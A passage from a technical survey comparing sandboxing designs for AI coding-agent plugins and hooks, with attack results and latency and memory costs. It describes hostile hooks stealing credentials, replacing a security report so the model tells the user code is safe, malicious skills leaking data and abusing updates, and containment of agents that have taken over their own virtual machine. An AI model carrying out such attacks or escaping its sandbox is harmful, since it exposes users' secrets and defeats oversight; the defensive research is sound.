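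Isolation is also weaker on macOS versions before 26, which don't support the virtual machine. On those versions, Osaurus uses Seatbelt rules that restrict where a command can write but don't stop it from reading the host's files, so the formatter could read the SSH key. On any Mac, the default network setting allows connections to every destination, though a user with the virtual machine can limit an agent to listed domains.

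### A manifest for the formatter

The manifest below describes a formatter that the developer has compiled to WebAssembly. It combines features of EmDash, Wassette and IronClaw, but no major harness runs its hooks from a manifest like this.

```json
{
  "name": "quote-formatter",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "code": "formatter.wasm",
  "hook": { "event": "after-edit", "files": ["*.js", "*.ts"] },
  "functions": [
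    "read_edited_file",
    "read_style_settings",
    "replace_edited_file"
  ],
  "directories": [],
  "hosts": [],
  "secrets": [],
  "limits": { "memory_mb": 128, "seconds": 2, "writes": 1 }
}
```

None of the three functions takes a path. The harness sets which file each one refers to, so the formatter can't deliberately name a different file or become a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

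Suppose the model edits `login.js`:

1. The harness finds the formatter's hook and confirms that the code matches the version the developer approved.
2. It starts a new instance with empty memory and connects the three functions to `login.js` and the project's style settings.
3. The formatter calls `read_edited_file`, and the harness copies the text into the formatter's linear memory.
4. The formatter reads the style settings in the same way and changes the quotation marks in its own copy of the text.
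5. It calls `replace_edited_file` with the result.
6. The harness confirms that nobody has changed the file in the meantime and that the new text still describes the same program, and then saves it.
7. The harness discards the instance.

A malicious update would have few options. If it imported WASI's file functions to look for the SSH key, it wouldn't start, because the harness doesn't supply them. If it added a host to the manifest, the developer would have to approve the change. It couldn't leave a background process running, because none of the functions it was granted starts one. It could still return sabotaged code, which the check in step 6 is meant to catch.

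The formatter also couldn't start Prettier as a separate program, so Prettier would have to run inside the sandbox with it.

### Functions that grant too much

The protection depends on how narrow the granted functions are. If the harness replaced `read_edited_file` with a function that reads any file in the project, the formatter could read a password file the developer had left there. A function that runs any command would remove almost all of the protection, because the command would run outside the sandbox.

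Taylor and Kane promise that an EmDash plugin can perform only the actions in its manifest, but those actions can be broad. Their sample plugin is allowed to read content and send email, and EmDash's documentation describes no limit on who receives the email. A malicious update could send the site's content to a stranger without requesting any new permission. A function that sends a fixed notice to the site's editors would do the same job more safely.

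Narrow functions take more work because somebody has to design one for each kind of job. Wassette's sample policy avoids that work by granting read and write access to a whole workspace. In a software project, this is as risky as sharing a writable folder with a virtual machine, because a hostile component could plant code that later runs on the host.

### Resource exhaustion through WASI

Yu and colleagues studied a different weakness, in which a WebAssembly program stays inside its sandbox but uses so much of the machine's resources that other programs run poorly. They traced which operating-system functions a program can trigger through WASI and an extended version called WASIX, then tested several strategies on 2024 versions of Wasmtime and Wasmer.

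A malicious program could use up processor time, disk space and disk bandwidth. In one case it reduced the system's disk performance to almost nothing. Some attacks made the kernel or the runtime do the work. These are harder to stop because limits on the program don't cover work done elsewhere. Fuel limits the program's own computation, but Yu and colleagues consider it unsuitable for long-running services.

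This is a serious problem for a company that runs many customers' programs on one server. It matters less for the formatter, which could not use most of these strategies because it runs briefly and has no WASI file access. Its remaining functions still need their own limits, such as the manifest's limit of one write. IronClaw similarly limits logging to 1,000 entries of 4 KB each, which prevents a tool from filling the disk with log messages.

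### Flaws in the runtime

The isolation boundary is software and can have bugs. A WebAssembly runtime or V8 compiles untrusted code to machine code, and if it omits a necessary check, that code may be able to read or change memory outside its sandbox. When the runtime shares a process with the harness, that memory includes the harness's credentials.

Microsoft describes Wasmtime's isolation as equal to that of modern browser engines. Those engines receive intense scrutiny, but their makers still regularly fix exploitable flaws. Chrome runs web pages in processes that the operating system restricts, rather than relying only on its JavaScript engine, V8, for isolation.

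BenjaminPrice's version of the EmDash sandbox runs plugins in a separate process, so a plugin that broke out of its isolate would not have direct access to the main program's memory. It might still have the rights of the account that runs the server. A harness can also have the operating system block the plugin process from the developer's files and the network. A formatter that escaped from the runtime would then need a second flaw to reach the SSH key.

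## Which attacks each approach stops

A plugin can do harm by escaping the runtime, but most other attacks don't require a flaw in the software. A hostile plugin can misuse the permissions the user has given it.

The table compares five designs against seven harms.

- **Trusted plugin:** the code runs inside the harness with all its rights.
- **Token gate alone:** the harness issues tokens, but the plugin still runs under the developer's account.
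- **VM alone:** one virtual machine holds the whole harness, with a shared project folder and a fixed list of network destinations.
- **Isolated runtime with grants:** the plugin can call only the functions in its approved manifest.
- **VM with a token-checked bridge:** the plugin has its own virtual machine with no network card or shared folder, and a gate on the host checks a token for every request.

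"Test" means the verdict is based on an experiment with the design or a closely related one. "Reasoning" means the verdict is based on how the design works or on its documentation. The verdicts apply when the plugin has only the permissions its job requires.

| Does the design stop it? | Trusted plugin | Token gate alone | VM alone | Isolated runtime with grants | VM with a token-checked bridge |
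|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an unrelated credential | No (test) | No (reasoning) | Partly (reasoning) | Yes (reasoning) | Yes (test) |
| Sending permitted data to a stranger | No (test) | No (test) | Partly (test) | Partly (reasoning) | Mostly (test) |
| Falsifying tool output before the model reads it | No (test) | No (reasoning) | No (reasoning) | Partly, with typed results (reasoning) | Partly, with typed results (reasoning) |
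| Using a permission after its purpose has ended | No (reasoning) | Partly (reasoning) | Partly (reasoning) | Partly (reasoning) | Yes (test) |
| Gaining permissions through an update | No (test) | No (reasoning) | Partly (reasoning) | Yes (reasoning) | Yes (reasoning) |
| Exhausting the machine | No (test) | No (reasoning) | Mostly (reasoning) | Partly (test) | Mostly (reasoning) |
| Breaking the boundary itself | No boundary | No boundary | Partly (test) | Partly (reasoning) | Partly (reasoning) |

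### Unrelated credentials

HookPry used shell-command hooks to steal credentials on all seven harnesses, and a plugin running inside the harness process can access at least as much as those hooks can. Checking capability tokens alone leaves SSH keys just as exposed. Running the whole harness in a virtual machine protects only the keys that stay on the host.

In an isolated runtime, the formatter has no function it can call to get the key. The closest experiment used TACIT's protected secrets, but it didn't test deliberate attempts to defeat the compiler.

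Tracekit Box provides some evidence for the bridge. Ghosh ran 13 end-to-end checks on real virtual machines. In one, the host added a secret to a request for its approved destination and blocked the same secret when it appeared in a different part of a request. These checks confirm that the mechanism works, but no attacker tried to defeat it. Tracekit Box also consults a separate signing service about each request, whereas the design in the table would check a token.

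### Dangerous combinations of permissions

Permission to read files is fairly harmless if the contents stay on the machine, and so is network access if the plugin has nothing private to send. A plugin with both permissions can leak the developer's source code. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the general problem semantic privilege escalation, in which a series of individually authorised calls has a combined effect that nobody meant to allow. A gate that checks each call separately can't detect this.

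Separate sandboxes don't stop one plugin's data from reaching another through the model. If one plugin reads a file and returns the text to the model, the model may pass that text to another plugin that has network access.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) scanned 1,520 skills from ClawHub for eight abilities, such as reading files, sending network requests and starting programs, and drew up a list of ten forbidden combinations of these abilities. Of these skills, 57.2% matched a forbidden combination on their own. The remaining 651 form 211,575 possible pairs, and 22.25% of those pairs matched at least one.

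Most of the matches were false alarms. A human reviewer, assisted by two models, checked a sample of 200, and the results suggest that about 18% of matches, or perhaps 4% of all pairs, are real risks. The most common combination was file reading with network access, and only two of its 20 sampled matches were real risks. A harness that banned every such pair would refuse far more harmless combinations than dangerous ones.

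Wang and colleagues also asked six models to download and run a program. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a matching pair of skills, so the pair did not make them more likely to comply. A hook runs its own code whether or not the model complies, so a hostile hook can carry out an attack with the permissions alone.

A ban on combinations works best for plugins with narrow jobs. The formatter never needs the network, so the harness can deny it all network access, as AgentCap's policy can. A plugin that needs both permissions requires a rule about which data may go where. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a broker called GERMLINE that enforces such rules. In one workflow, GERMLINE let a tool send an invoice to an outside text-recognition service but a payslip only to the agent. An agent completed seven document tasks with a compliant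 version of the software and with five versions that contained hidden code. The researchers detected no leaks of the secrets they had planted.

### Sends to an approved destination

A fixed list of permitted destinations can't stop a plugin from sending the wrong data to one of them. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) tested this with malicious skills from published collections, each paired with a harmless counterpart. The skills ran in Hermes and OpenClaw, in containers where all traffic except the channel to the model had to pass through a proxy.

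In one system, a model drafts a "ticket" for each task before the task starts, and ordinary code checks every outgoing request against it. The recipient must be the one the task names, the content must pass a check that it is what the task should deliver, and the total sent must stay within the task's limit. The system it was compared with used a fixed list of destinations and an overall limit.

| Defence | Attempted attacks that got through | All attack runs that got through | Harmless runs blocked |
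|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Fixed list | 75.0% | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Ticket for each task | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first two columns differ because in most attack runs the agent never attempted the harmful send. When an attack reused the task's own recipient, the fixed list let every attempt through.

The difference in blocked attacks is convincing, but the difference in harmless runs probably isn't. A ticket can't allow a request that the fixed list would refuse, so the list's 5.7% probably comes from chance differences between runs. The test also favored the tickets because legitimate deliveries were unencrypted, so the gate could read them, while the injected sends were encrypted. A plugin might still leak a secret by hiding it in the one report it was allowed to send.

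These results support three cells in the table. A trusted plugin has no gate. A virtual machine with a fixed network policy resembles the fixed list, and a gate at the only way out resembles the bridge. An isolated runtime falls somewhere between. If its manifest only lists permitted hosts, it has the same weakness as the fixed list. EmDash's function for sending email also doesn't limit the recipients. A host function that checks each recipient and message would do better, but it would be doing the same job as the token gate.

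Checking tool calls without also isolating the plugin is less effective. *AGATE* (2026) notes that a hook on tool calls can inspect a proposed call but not everything the resulting programs do. Gao and colleagues also tested SkillGuard, which checks each tool call in Claude Code against a skill's permissions. It checked what type of permission a shell command needed but not where the command sent data, and every attempted attack got through. SkillGuard doesn't use tokens, but a token check at the same point would have the same limitation.

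### Falsified tool output

Some hooks are meant to change what the model reads. *Orchestral AI* (2026), which describes a framework for running agents, lists shortening, summarising and formatting as uses for hooks that run after a tool. These uses are legitimate, but a hook that can do any of them can also mislead the model.

In an example from Li and colleagues' HookPry, a user asks for a security check of some source code, and the checking tool correctly reports passwords in the code and a flaw that could let an attacker run commands. A hostile hook replaces this report with one that lists no vulnerabilities, so the model tells the user that the code is safe. Attacks of this type succeeded in 71.4% of runs, averaged across the seven harnesses.

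A sandbox wouldn't have stopped the hook from returning false output, because returning output is the hook's normal function and requires no file, credential or network connection. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) runs tools in WebAssembly and points out that their output still enters the model's next prompt, where it can act as an instruction. A capability token for editing output has the same limit, because it permits the edit but doesn't ensure that the new text is true.

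The best defence is to limit the hook to a typed result, meaning that the harness accepts only a fixed kind of value and checks it. For example, a plugin that shortens long test reports can falsely write "all tests passed" if it returns free text. If it may return only the numbers of the lines to keep, the harness can copy those lines from the original report, and the plugin can't invent anything. It could still leave out a failure, so the harness should always keep the error lines and the test program's own pass or fail signal.

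Summaries are harder because they need free text. The harness can label a summary as the plugin's work and let the model open the original. Li and colleagues recommend keeping original outputs and recording how each hook changed them.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies typed values to the next step, when a model acts on what it has read. Once trusted code has checked a file path from an error log, the path can fill the path field of a request, but it can't determine which tool is used or mark the request as approved. In 400 trials on software projects, no unauthorised action got past the gate, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. The system doesn't check whether the log is true, so a false security report could still mislead the user. Typed results appear not to have been tested against hostile hooks, so the "partly" verdict is based on reasoning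 rather than on test results.

### Permissions that last too long

A trusted plugin has no specific permission that could expire. With a token gate alone, a token's expiry matters only where something else enforces it, such as a cloud provider's server. In a virtual machine, the plugin keeps its access until the developer deletes the machine, which may be weeks after the task.

Isolated runtimes range from IronClaw, which starts a fresh instance for every call, to Wassette, whose permissions persist. The bridge is the best fit because the gate can withdraw a permission while the plugin is still running. Portico blocked every attempt by an agent to reuse an old permission, and that result should also hold for hostile code behind a bridge, because the code has no other route. Santos-Grueiro's newer system also ties each permission to one exact action and uses it up before the action runs, so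 a stolen copy is useless afterwards.

### Updates that widen permissions

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a "consent gap" in which one approval gives a skill lasting permission to read and write files, download code and use the network. In a December 2025 demonstration, security researchers used this gap to run live ransomware through a skill. HookPry exploited a similar gap with updates that added hooks to trusted plugins.

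When a plugin update requests more permissions, the host should ask for approval again. Owncast's *Plugin Permissions* describes a live-streaming server that marks such a plugin as needing approval and doesn't load the update until an administrator agrees. The server accepts reductions in permissions without asking. For agent plugins, the host should also compare the hooks in the old and new versions. In synaps_cli, a small command-line tool, *update_diff.rs* lists the hooks and permissions that an update adds or removes.

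Browser extensions show how hard it is to decide when to ask users to approve permissions. According to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the browser compares the warnings that users see rather than the permissions themselves. An extension that can already read a user's history doesn't trigger a new warning by requesting the most visited sites, because the history reveals them. This avoids pointless prompts, but some permission changes also pass without one.

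Permission prompts can annoy developers even when they are justified. Idrees (2025), in *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, complained that a small bug fix could disable an extension for thousands of users. Oliver Dunk replied that Chrome had behaved as expected, because the update had added access to a new address on the user's own machine. The address looks like a leftover from development, and the prompt would have given the developer a reason to remove it.

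In the table, the isolated runtime and the bridge stop an update from gaining permissions because the harness compares the new manifest with the old one. This conclusion is based on documentation such as EmDash's and assumes that users read what they approve. A virtual machine confines an update but lets it use everything inside the machine. A token gate alone doesn't stop the update, because the new code needs no token.

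Renewed consent also requires an accurate initial declaration of what a skill needs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* observes that skills don't have to provide one, so nobody can tell whether a given sandbox is restrictive enough. A manifest solves this only if the harness enforces it.

### Files that leave a sandbox

A host program should trust a file from a sandbox no more than a file from a stranger. A file that is harmless inside the sandbox may cause harm outside it, depending on which program reads it. This applies to all three designs with a boundary, however strong the boundary is.

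*Sandlock* (2026), which confines agent code with Linux's own security features, can hold back a program's file changes, show them to the user, and save or discard them. Tracekit Box requires explicit consent for changes to sensitive files. It also refuses a set of changes if Git would parse it differently than Tracekit Box does, because the host might then apply changes it had not approved.

Santos-Grueiro classifies outputs by their effect. A comment that quotes an error log is plain data, but a change to source code or settings can alter what a program does, so the gate has to authorise that exact change. If no automatic check like the formatter's is possible, someone has to review the change.

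### Exhaustion and escape

A plugin can use up a machine's resources maliciously or by accident. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a bug report about a helper agent that automatically answered "yes" to a program's prompts and filled the disk with an 851 GB file. HookPry's attacks to hijack computing power succeeded in 93.4% of runs, averaged across harnesses.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limits on processor time, memory and elapsed time. A token gate can't impose these limits on code that runs outside it. A virtual machine has a fixed share of memory and processors, though a plugin can still fill a shared folder. The bridge removes the shared folder but needs its own limit on requests. The isolated runtime is rated only "partly" because of the WASI attacks that Yu and colleagues demonstrated.

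The clearest test of the boundary itself is an AI model's escape from an ordinary virtual machine. The evidence on isolated runtimes comes from a long record of browser flaws, and nobody seems to have tested both approaches against the same attacker. A bridge across the boundary adds code that could contain a flaw, but it can also limit the damage.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for agents that have already taken over their virtual machine, including the kernel. A second virtual machine holds the policy, the credentials and the log, and the processor's hardware keeps the two machines apart even if the host's operating system is hostile. The agent's machine can reach the outside only through a socket and a file system, both of which the second machine serves. An agent that controls its own kernel therefore still can't read the credentials or change the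 policy.

Abdollahi and colleagues support this claim with a security analysis, and they tested the prototype's function and speed. They exclude resource exhaustion, false output and misuse of permitted services from its guarantees. Even with a very strong isolation boundary, those harms have to be addressed with resource limits, typed results and narrow permissions.

### A head-to-head test

The approaches have been tested against different attackers. HookPry used hostile hooks, and its results are strong evidence against running plugins as trusted code. Most token systems were tested against a deceived model that could only propose actions. The evidence for virtual machines comes from their use in cloud services, functional checks and one notable escape. The case for isolated runtimes is mainly an argument from their design. A row in the table may therefore compare experimental results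 for one approach with an argument for another.

No published study appears to run the same hostile plugins through all five designs. Prasakis writes that comparing isolation methods under a stated threat model "deserves a study of its own". *RuntimeTickets* comes closest, but it compares gates and scanners and includes no virtual machine or isolated runtime.

Narrower comparisons suggest that enforcement outside the model matters. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026) tested skills that get the agent to change their code while it runs. One type of attack succeeded 42.3% of the time without a defence, 24.0% when the agent was told not to modify the code, and never when the operating system's kernel blocked the changes. *AgentCanary* (2026) ran the same tests on three add-on defences for agents. Two generally raised the overall security score by about 2 to 8 points, the third made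 almost no difference, and the defences sometimes made the agent less useful.

A full comparison could start with HookPry's 40 attacks and *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills whose behaviour was confirmed by running them. The comparison would need to measure each harm from outside the plugin.

| Harm | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Unrelated credential | Whether a planted key appears in anything the plugin writes or sends |
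| Permitted data | Whether marked data reaches a recipient, or goes out in an amount, that the task didn't call for |
| Falsified output | Whether the model's final answer agrees with the tool's original result |
| Expired permission | Whether a request succeeds after the task has ended |
| Update | Whether new code gains access before approval, and how many people approve it |
| Exhaustion | How much other programs on the machine slow down |
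| Broken boundary | Whether the plugin's code runs on the host |

The test should pair every hostile plugin with a similar harmless one, so that a design can't score well by blocking everything. It should also record whether each attack started. If a plugin fails because nobody has adapted it to WebAssembly, that failure isn't evidence that WebAssembly stops the attack.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) found that broad permissions help agents finish their tasks but can reopen routes for attack. The same people should therefore write the permissions for every design before they see the attacks, and the results should include how many harmless tasks each policy allowed.

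Forty attacks would be enough to show large differences, but not to establish that a boundary is safe. By the statistical method that Li and colleagues use, zero successes in 40 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 8.8%. Escapes are rare and depend on the attacker's skill, so they need a separate test in which expert attackers, or capable models, know the design and have the same time to break each boundary.

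## What each approach costs in time and memory

Developers may switch off a sandbox that noticeably slows the agent, even if it stops many attacks. The overhead has four sources that people often confuse: starting the sandbox, sending requests and replies across its boundary, running the plugin's code inside it, and holding memory while it exists. A microVM is slow to start but runs code at nearly full speed, while WebAssembly is closer to the reverse, so a single overhead figure is of little use for either.

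### Starting a sandbox

The best-known startup time for a microVM is 125 milliseconds. AWS published this figure for Firecracker in 2018, for the default machine size on an i3.metal server, and the research paper *Firecracker* gives the same number. According to the specification, quoted in a 2021 blog post also called *Firecracker*, the time runs from when Firecracker receives the request to start the machine until Linux launches its first program. It excludes setting up the network beforehand and starting the plugin afterwards.

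*Nanvix* (2026), which presents an operating system for short-lived cloud jobs, includes a fuller measurement. The researchers ran a small echo web server on a 20-core Intel Xeon machine with 32 GiB of memory and timed how long a reply took when nothing was running before the request was sent. Firecracker took a median of 1,055 milliseconds, more than eight times the usual figure. A noticeable part of that time was spent on the network, which a sealed formatter wouldn't need, so the time for the formatter is probably between the two figures.

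Most of the delay comes from booting Linux, not from the hardware boundary. In the same test, Hyperlight, which creates a very small virtual machine without a full operating system, replied in 7.7 milliseconds. Firecracker can also skip the boot by restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already started, which took 69 milliseconds.

WebAssembly's start-up time depends on whether the runtime has to compile the plugin first. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared Wasmtime with Firecracker on an AMD Ryzen 7 5700U processor. Wasmtime took 5.6 milliseconds to start a function that returns its input, but 188 milliseconds to start an image-processing function, which had much more code to compile. Firecracker took about 95 milliseconds for either, or 30 when the researchers had prepared the network and other parts in advance. The Firecracker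 guests were stripped-down systems built for a single program, which may explain why they started so much faster than the Linux guests in *Nanvix*.

A harness can compile a plugin once, when the user installs it. *AWS Serverless Infrastructure from WebAssembly Components* (2026) found that compiling ahead of time made cold starts about eight times faster in Wasmtime 50. In one short benchmark in *WASP* (2026), a precompiled program took 6.15 milliseconds on its first run and 0.08 milliseconds on later runs, when the compiled code was already in memory. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime 1.0* (2022) reports 5 microseconds, but only for preparing a fresh instance of code that the runtime has already compiled and loaded.

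*Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (Varda, Pai and Gupta) gives the start-up time of a V8 isolate as "a few milliseconds", and the Bytecode Alliance puts it at about 5 milliseconds. Both are round figures with no stated hardware or workload. The first comes from Cloudflare, which sells isolates, and the second from the makers of a competing runtime.

Operating-system rules are also quick to apply. *Sandlock* restricts an ordinary Linux process. On a machine with a Ryzen 5 5500U processor, it ran a one-line command in about 6 milliseconds, about 5 milliseconds longer than without the sandbox. Docker took about 44 times as long.

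| Sandbox | Start-up time | What the time covers | Machine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Under 125 ms | Start request to first Linux program | AWS i3.metal server | AWS |
| Firecracker | 1,055 ms | Web request to reply, including the network | Xeon server | *Nanvix* |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | The same | The same | *Nanvix* |
| gVisor | 161 ms | The same | The same | *Nanvix* |
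| Ordinary process | 3.3 ms | The same | The same | *Nanvix* |
| Process with Sandlock's rules | 6 ms | Running one short command | Ryzen 5 5500U | *Sandlock* |
| Wasmtime, tiny function | 5.6 ms | Compiling and loading | Ryzen 7 5700U | Fiasco and colleagues |
| Wasmtime, image processing | 188 ms | Compiling and loading | Ryzen 7 5700U | Fiasco and colleagues |
| V8 isolate | A few ms | Starting the isolate | Not stated | Varda and colleagues |

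These are medians or averages, and slow starts can be much worse. One gVisor start in a hundred took longer than 1.18 seconds.

A plugin also has to load its libraries, which can take longer than creating the sandbox. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured loading times in *Readie* for Python code that agents write. Importing one large library from a shared image took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds, even with the library precompiled. Restoring a gVisor snapshot with the library already in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

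Storing a snapshot for every combination of libraries in the tests would have taken 279 GB of disk space. Readie instead learns from past scripts which libraries to group together. It chose 33 shared snapshots within a 10 GB limit, and it loads any missing libraries when a script arrives. On a server with two 48-core AMD EPYC processors, the average start took 0.77 seconds. When every method had the same disk space, start-up with Readie took about a third as long as with individual snapshots and about a sixth as long as with one large image.

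Taking three quarters of a second to restore a snapshot is acceptable before a data analysis that runs for a minute, but slow for a formatter that runs on every edit. The fitted restore time is 0.32 seconds plus 3.1 milliseconds per megabyte of snapshot, so even a nearly empty snapshot would delay each edit by about a third of a second.

### Crossing the boundary

Once a sandbox is running, sending it an event takes far less time than starting it. In *Nanvix*, a 32-byte web request and its reply took a median of 121 microseconds with an ordinary process, 240 with Firecracker and 387 with gVisor. Firecracker's microVM therefore added about 120 microseconds to each exchange.

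Abdollahi and colleagues built a direct channel between the two virtual machines in Airlock, their design for agents that have taken over their own machine. For 64-byte messages, the channel was slightly faster than an ordinary local connection inside one machine, at 31 microseconds against 35. For 256 KB messages, it took more than twice as long, at 375 microseconds against 172. A source file usually fits in a small message, but the output of a long test run may not.

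Checking a message's contents slows its delivery. In Sandlock, the kernel can enforce a simple rule about network ports without slowing messages. A rule about particular hosts requires a supervisor program to examine each message, which raised the round-trip time from 20 to 55 microseconds.

A WebAssembly plugin in the harness's own process avoids most of this communication. In *Write Once, Instrument Anywhere*, Gilbert, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested small WebAssembly components that run before and after calls between parts of a program, much as an agent's hooks do. Their test application was a hotel booking service on a 96-core Xeon server. When its WebAssembly parts ran in separate containers and communicated over the network, the service reached its limit at 2,500 requests a second. When they ran in one process, it handled 12,000 without reaching its limit, even with the hooks installed.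 A version in ordinary machine code, split across containers, handled 8,000. For this service, the way the parts communicated affected throughput more than WebAssembly's slower execution did.

Gilbert and colleagues also found that a hook with less access can be faster. Some of their hooks receive only the function's name, while others also receive a readable copy of its data. For the slowest type of data, a long list of strings, the hooks that received only the name were more than twice as fast. A plugin that counts tool calls doesn't need to read their results, so denying it that access saves time and protects the contents.

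### Running code inside

Ordinary computation runs only slightly slower in a virtual machine. It slows down more in WebAssembly, because the runtime adds safety checks and its compiler misses some optimisations. *AWS Serverless Infrastructure from WebAssembly Components* roughly estimates that native code runs 1.5 times as fast as WebAssembly.

The slowdown depends on the task. Fiasco and colleagues found that drawing a mathematical pattern took 162 milliseconds in Wasmtime and 151 in Firecracker, while image processing took 149 milliseconds in Wasmtime and 101 in Firecracker. In *TrustMee* (2026), a cryptographic check took 3.67 times as long in Wasmtime as in native code, even with the compiled program already in memory. Cryptography is an unusually bad case, so a factor of 1.5 is probably a better guide for a formatter.

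Other sandboxes slow code down mainly when it uses files or the network. *Caging the Agents* describes nine OpenClaw agents that a healthcare technology company ran in gVisor. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and reading files in sequence took roughly 20 to 40% longer. Neither delay mattered much, because each reply from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. The slower reads would affect a coding agent more if it searched thousands of files between replies.

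Sandlock had almost no effect on Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. Redis handled about 75,200 writes a second in the sandbox and 75,500 outside it, a difference within the usual variation between runs. In Docker it reached about 76% of its normal speed.

### A second virtual machine around OpenClaw

Measurements of whole tasks show how much of this overhead a user would notice. Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks with OpenClaw, six times in each configuration, on a Radxa Rock 5B+ development board, with OpenClaw calling GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. The baseline ran the agent and its security software together in one confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host can't read. Airlock moved the security software to a second one. The results therefore measure the overhead of adding a second confidential virtual machine to a system that already used one.

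The average local tool call took 1.28 seconds with Airlock, up 23% from 1.04 seconds in the baseline. Calls took no longer in disk-heavy tasks, 20% longer in memory-heavy tasks, and 39% longer in network-heavy tasks. Some of the increase may come from how the researchers divided the board, since the agent's machine had all three processor cores and 3 GB of memory in the baseline but only two cores and 2 GB with Airlock.

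Airlock slowed whole tasks by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because the agent spent over 70% of the time waiting for the model. An optional audit log added another 4%, for an average of 95.0 seconds. Before opening a secure web connection, Airlock waited an average of 259 milliseconds for an outside ledger to record it. With about 15 connections per task, these waits added up to 3.8 seconds.

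### Holding memory while idle

Firecracker's memory overhead is under 5 MB per microVM, according to its research paper, not counting the memory used by the guest's kernel and programs. Varda and colleagues say an isolate uses a few megabytes and a container uses hundreds. In *WASP*'s short benchmark, the process running precompiled code in Wasmtime peaked at about 49 MB of memory. That figure includes the runtime, so it doesn't measure how much memory each additional plugin needs.

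Faster starts often require more memory. Wasmtime's documentation recommends reserving a memory pool large enough for the maximum number of instances, so that a new plugin can take its memory from the pool immediately. Gilbert and colleagues' combined hotel service needed much more memory at high request rates because it kept instances for reuse.

A microVM that holds a whole harness also wastes memory while the harness waits for the model, because the host still holds as much memory as the last tool needed at its peak. Tide, a system by Wu and colleagues, keeps the harness and each tool in separate regions of memory. During a long wait for the model, Tide moves the harness's region to disk. When a tool exits, Tide discards that tool's region, since nothing will read it again.

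Wu and colleagues replayed six recorded tasks for each of three harnesses in Firecracker, on an Intel Xeon Gold server with 256 GB of memory.

| Harness | Reduction in memory held over time | Increase in harness time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% | 5.1% |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% | 1.1% |
| Codex | 34.2% | 1.9% |

This trade-off suits a cloud company with thousands of waiting agents. It would suit a formatter in its own microVM less well, because the formatter may run every few seconds and would have to wait for its memory to be read back from disk.

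### The cost of 400 hook events

Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in a session and one plugin has a hook before and after each call, so its hooks run 400 times. The table multiplies the figures above by 400, using AgentCap's median times for the token. The totals for sandboxes that stay running also include one startup. The measurements come from different machines, so only the large differences mean much.

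| What the harness does at each event | Time per event | Total for 400 events |
|---|---|---|
| Issues and checks a token, with no boundary | 0.15 ms | 0.06 s |
| Calls a precompiled WebAssembly plugin | 0.08 ms | 0.04 s |
| Sends the event to a running process | 0.12 ms | 0.05 s |
| Sends the event to a running microVM | 0.24 ms | 1.2 s |
| Starts a new process | 3.3 ms | 1.3 s |
| Starts a new V8 isolate | About 5 ms | 2 s |
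| Starts a process with Sandlock's rules | 6 ms | 2.4 s |
| Restores a microVM from a snapshot | 69 ms | 28 s |
| Boots a microVM, counting only to the first Linux program | 125 ms | 50 s |
| Boots a microVM and waits for its first reply | 1,055 ms | 422 s |

In the Airlock baseline, a step took about 6.5 seconds of model time and a local tool call took about one second, so a session of 200 steps with one call each would last about 25 minutes. Booting a microVM for every event would add as much as seven minutes, or 28%. Restoring snapshots instead would add about 2%, which many developers might accept for a single plugin. With ten such plugins, the machine would have to restore 4,000 snapshots during the session.

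Fresh virtual machines are a poor fit for hooks because hooks run often and finish quickly. A one-second boot adds little to a two-minute test suite, but a hook that checks one argument may finish in less than a millisecond, so nearly all of its time would be spent starting the machine. Keeping the microVM running avoids this delay, as does putting an isolated runtime inside the harness.

Between those two, the plugin's own running time matters more than the time spent crossing the boundary. If WebAssembly code takes 1.5 times as long as native code, a microVM that is already running is faster for any job that takes more than about a third of a millisecond natively. Formatting a file might take 20 milliseconds natively and 30 in WebAssembly. Over 400 events the difference would be four seconds, far more than the time either boundary adds. The microVM would use more memory, however.

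Reusing a sandbox also weakens it. Varda and colleagues warn that developers may reuse a slow-starting container for several tasks and compromise its security. Keeping a microVM running only for the formatter keeps other plugins' data out, but a background process from one event could still be running at the next. WebAssembly largely avoids this trade-off because a runtime can keep the compiled code and give each event fresh memory. At the Bytecode Alliance's figure of 5 microseconds per instance, creating 400 fresh instances would take two milliseconds.

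The token's total of 0.06 seconds covers only signing and checking, so a fair comparison has to include the overhead of the boundary a token needs.

Suppose the formatter runs in its own microVM, which stays on for the session. At each event it makes three requests to the gate under one token: to read the file, read the style settings and write the result. Starting the machine and delivering 400 events takes 1.15 seconds. Issuing 400 tokens and checking 1,200 requests adds 0.12 seconds, and carrying those requests across the boundary adds 0.29 seconds. The total is about 1.6 seconds, two thirds of which is the boot. If the harness boots the machine while the developer types the first instruction, the remaining delay is about half a second, spread over 25 minutes. The machine's memory stays in use for the whole session, even though the formatter works for only a few seconds of it.

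## What each approach breaks in existing plugins

Running the formatter in its own microVM adds only about half a second to a session, but someone first has to change the plugin to work there. Every isolation boundary requires this kind of work, much of it from plugin authors, some of whom no longer maintain their code.

### What an in-process hook takes for granted

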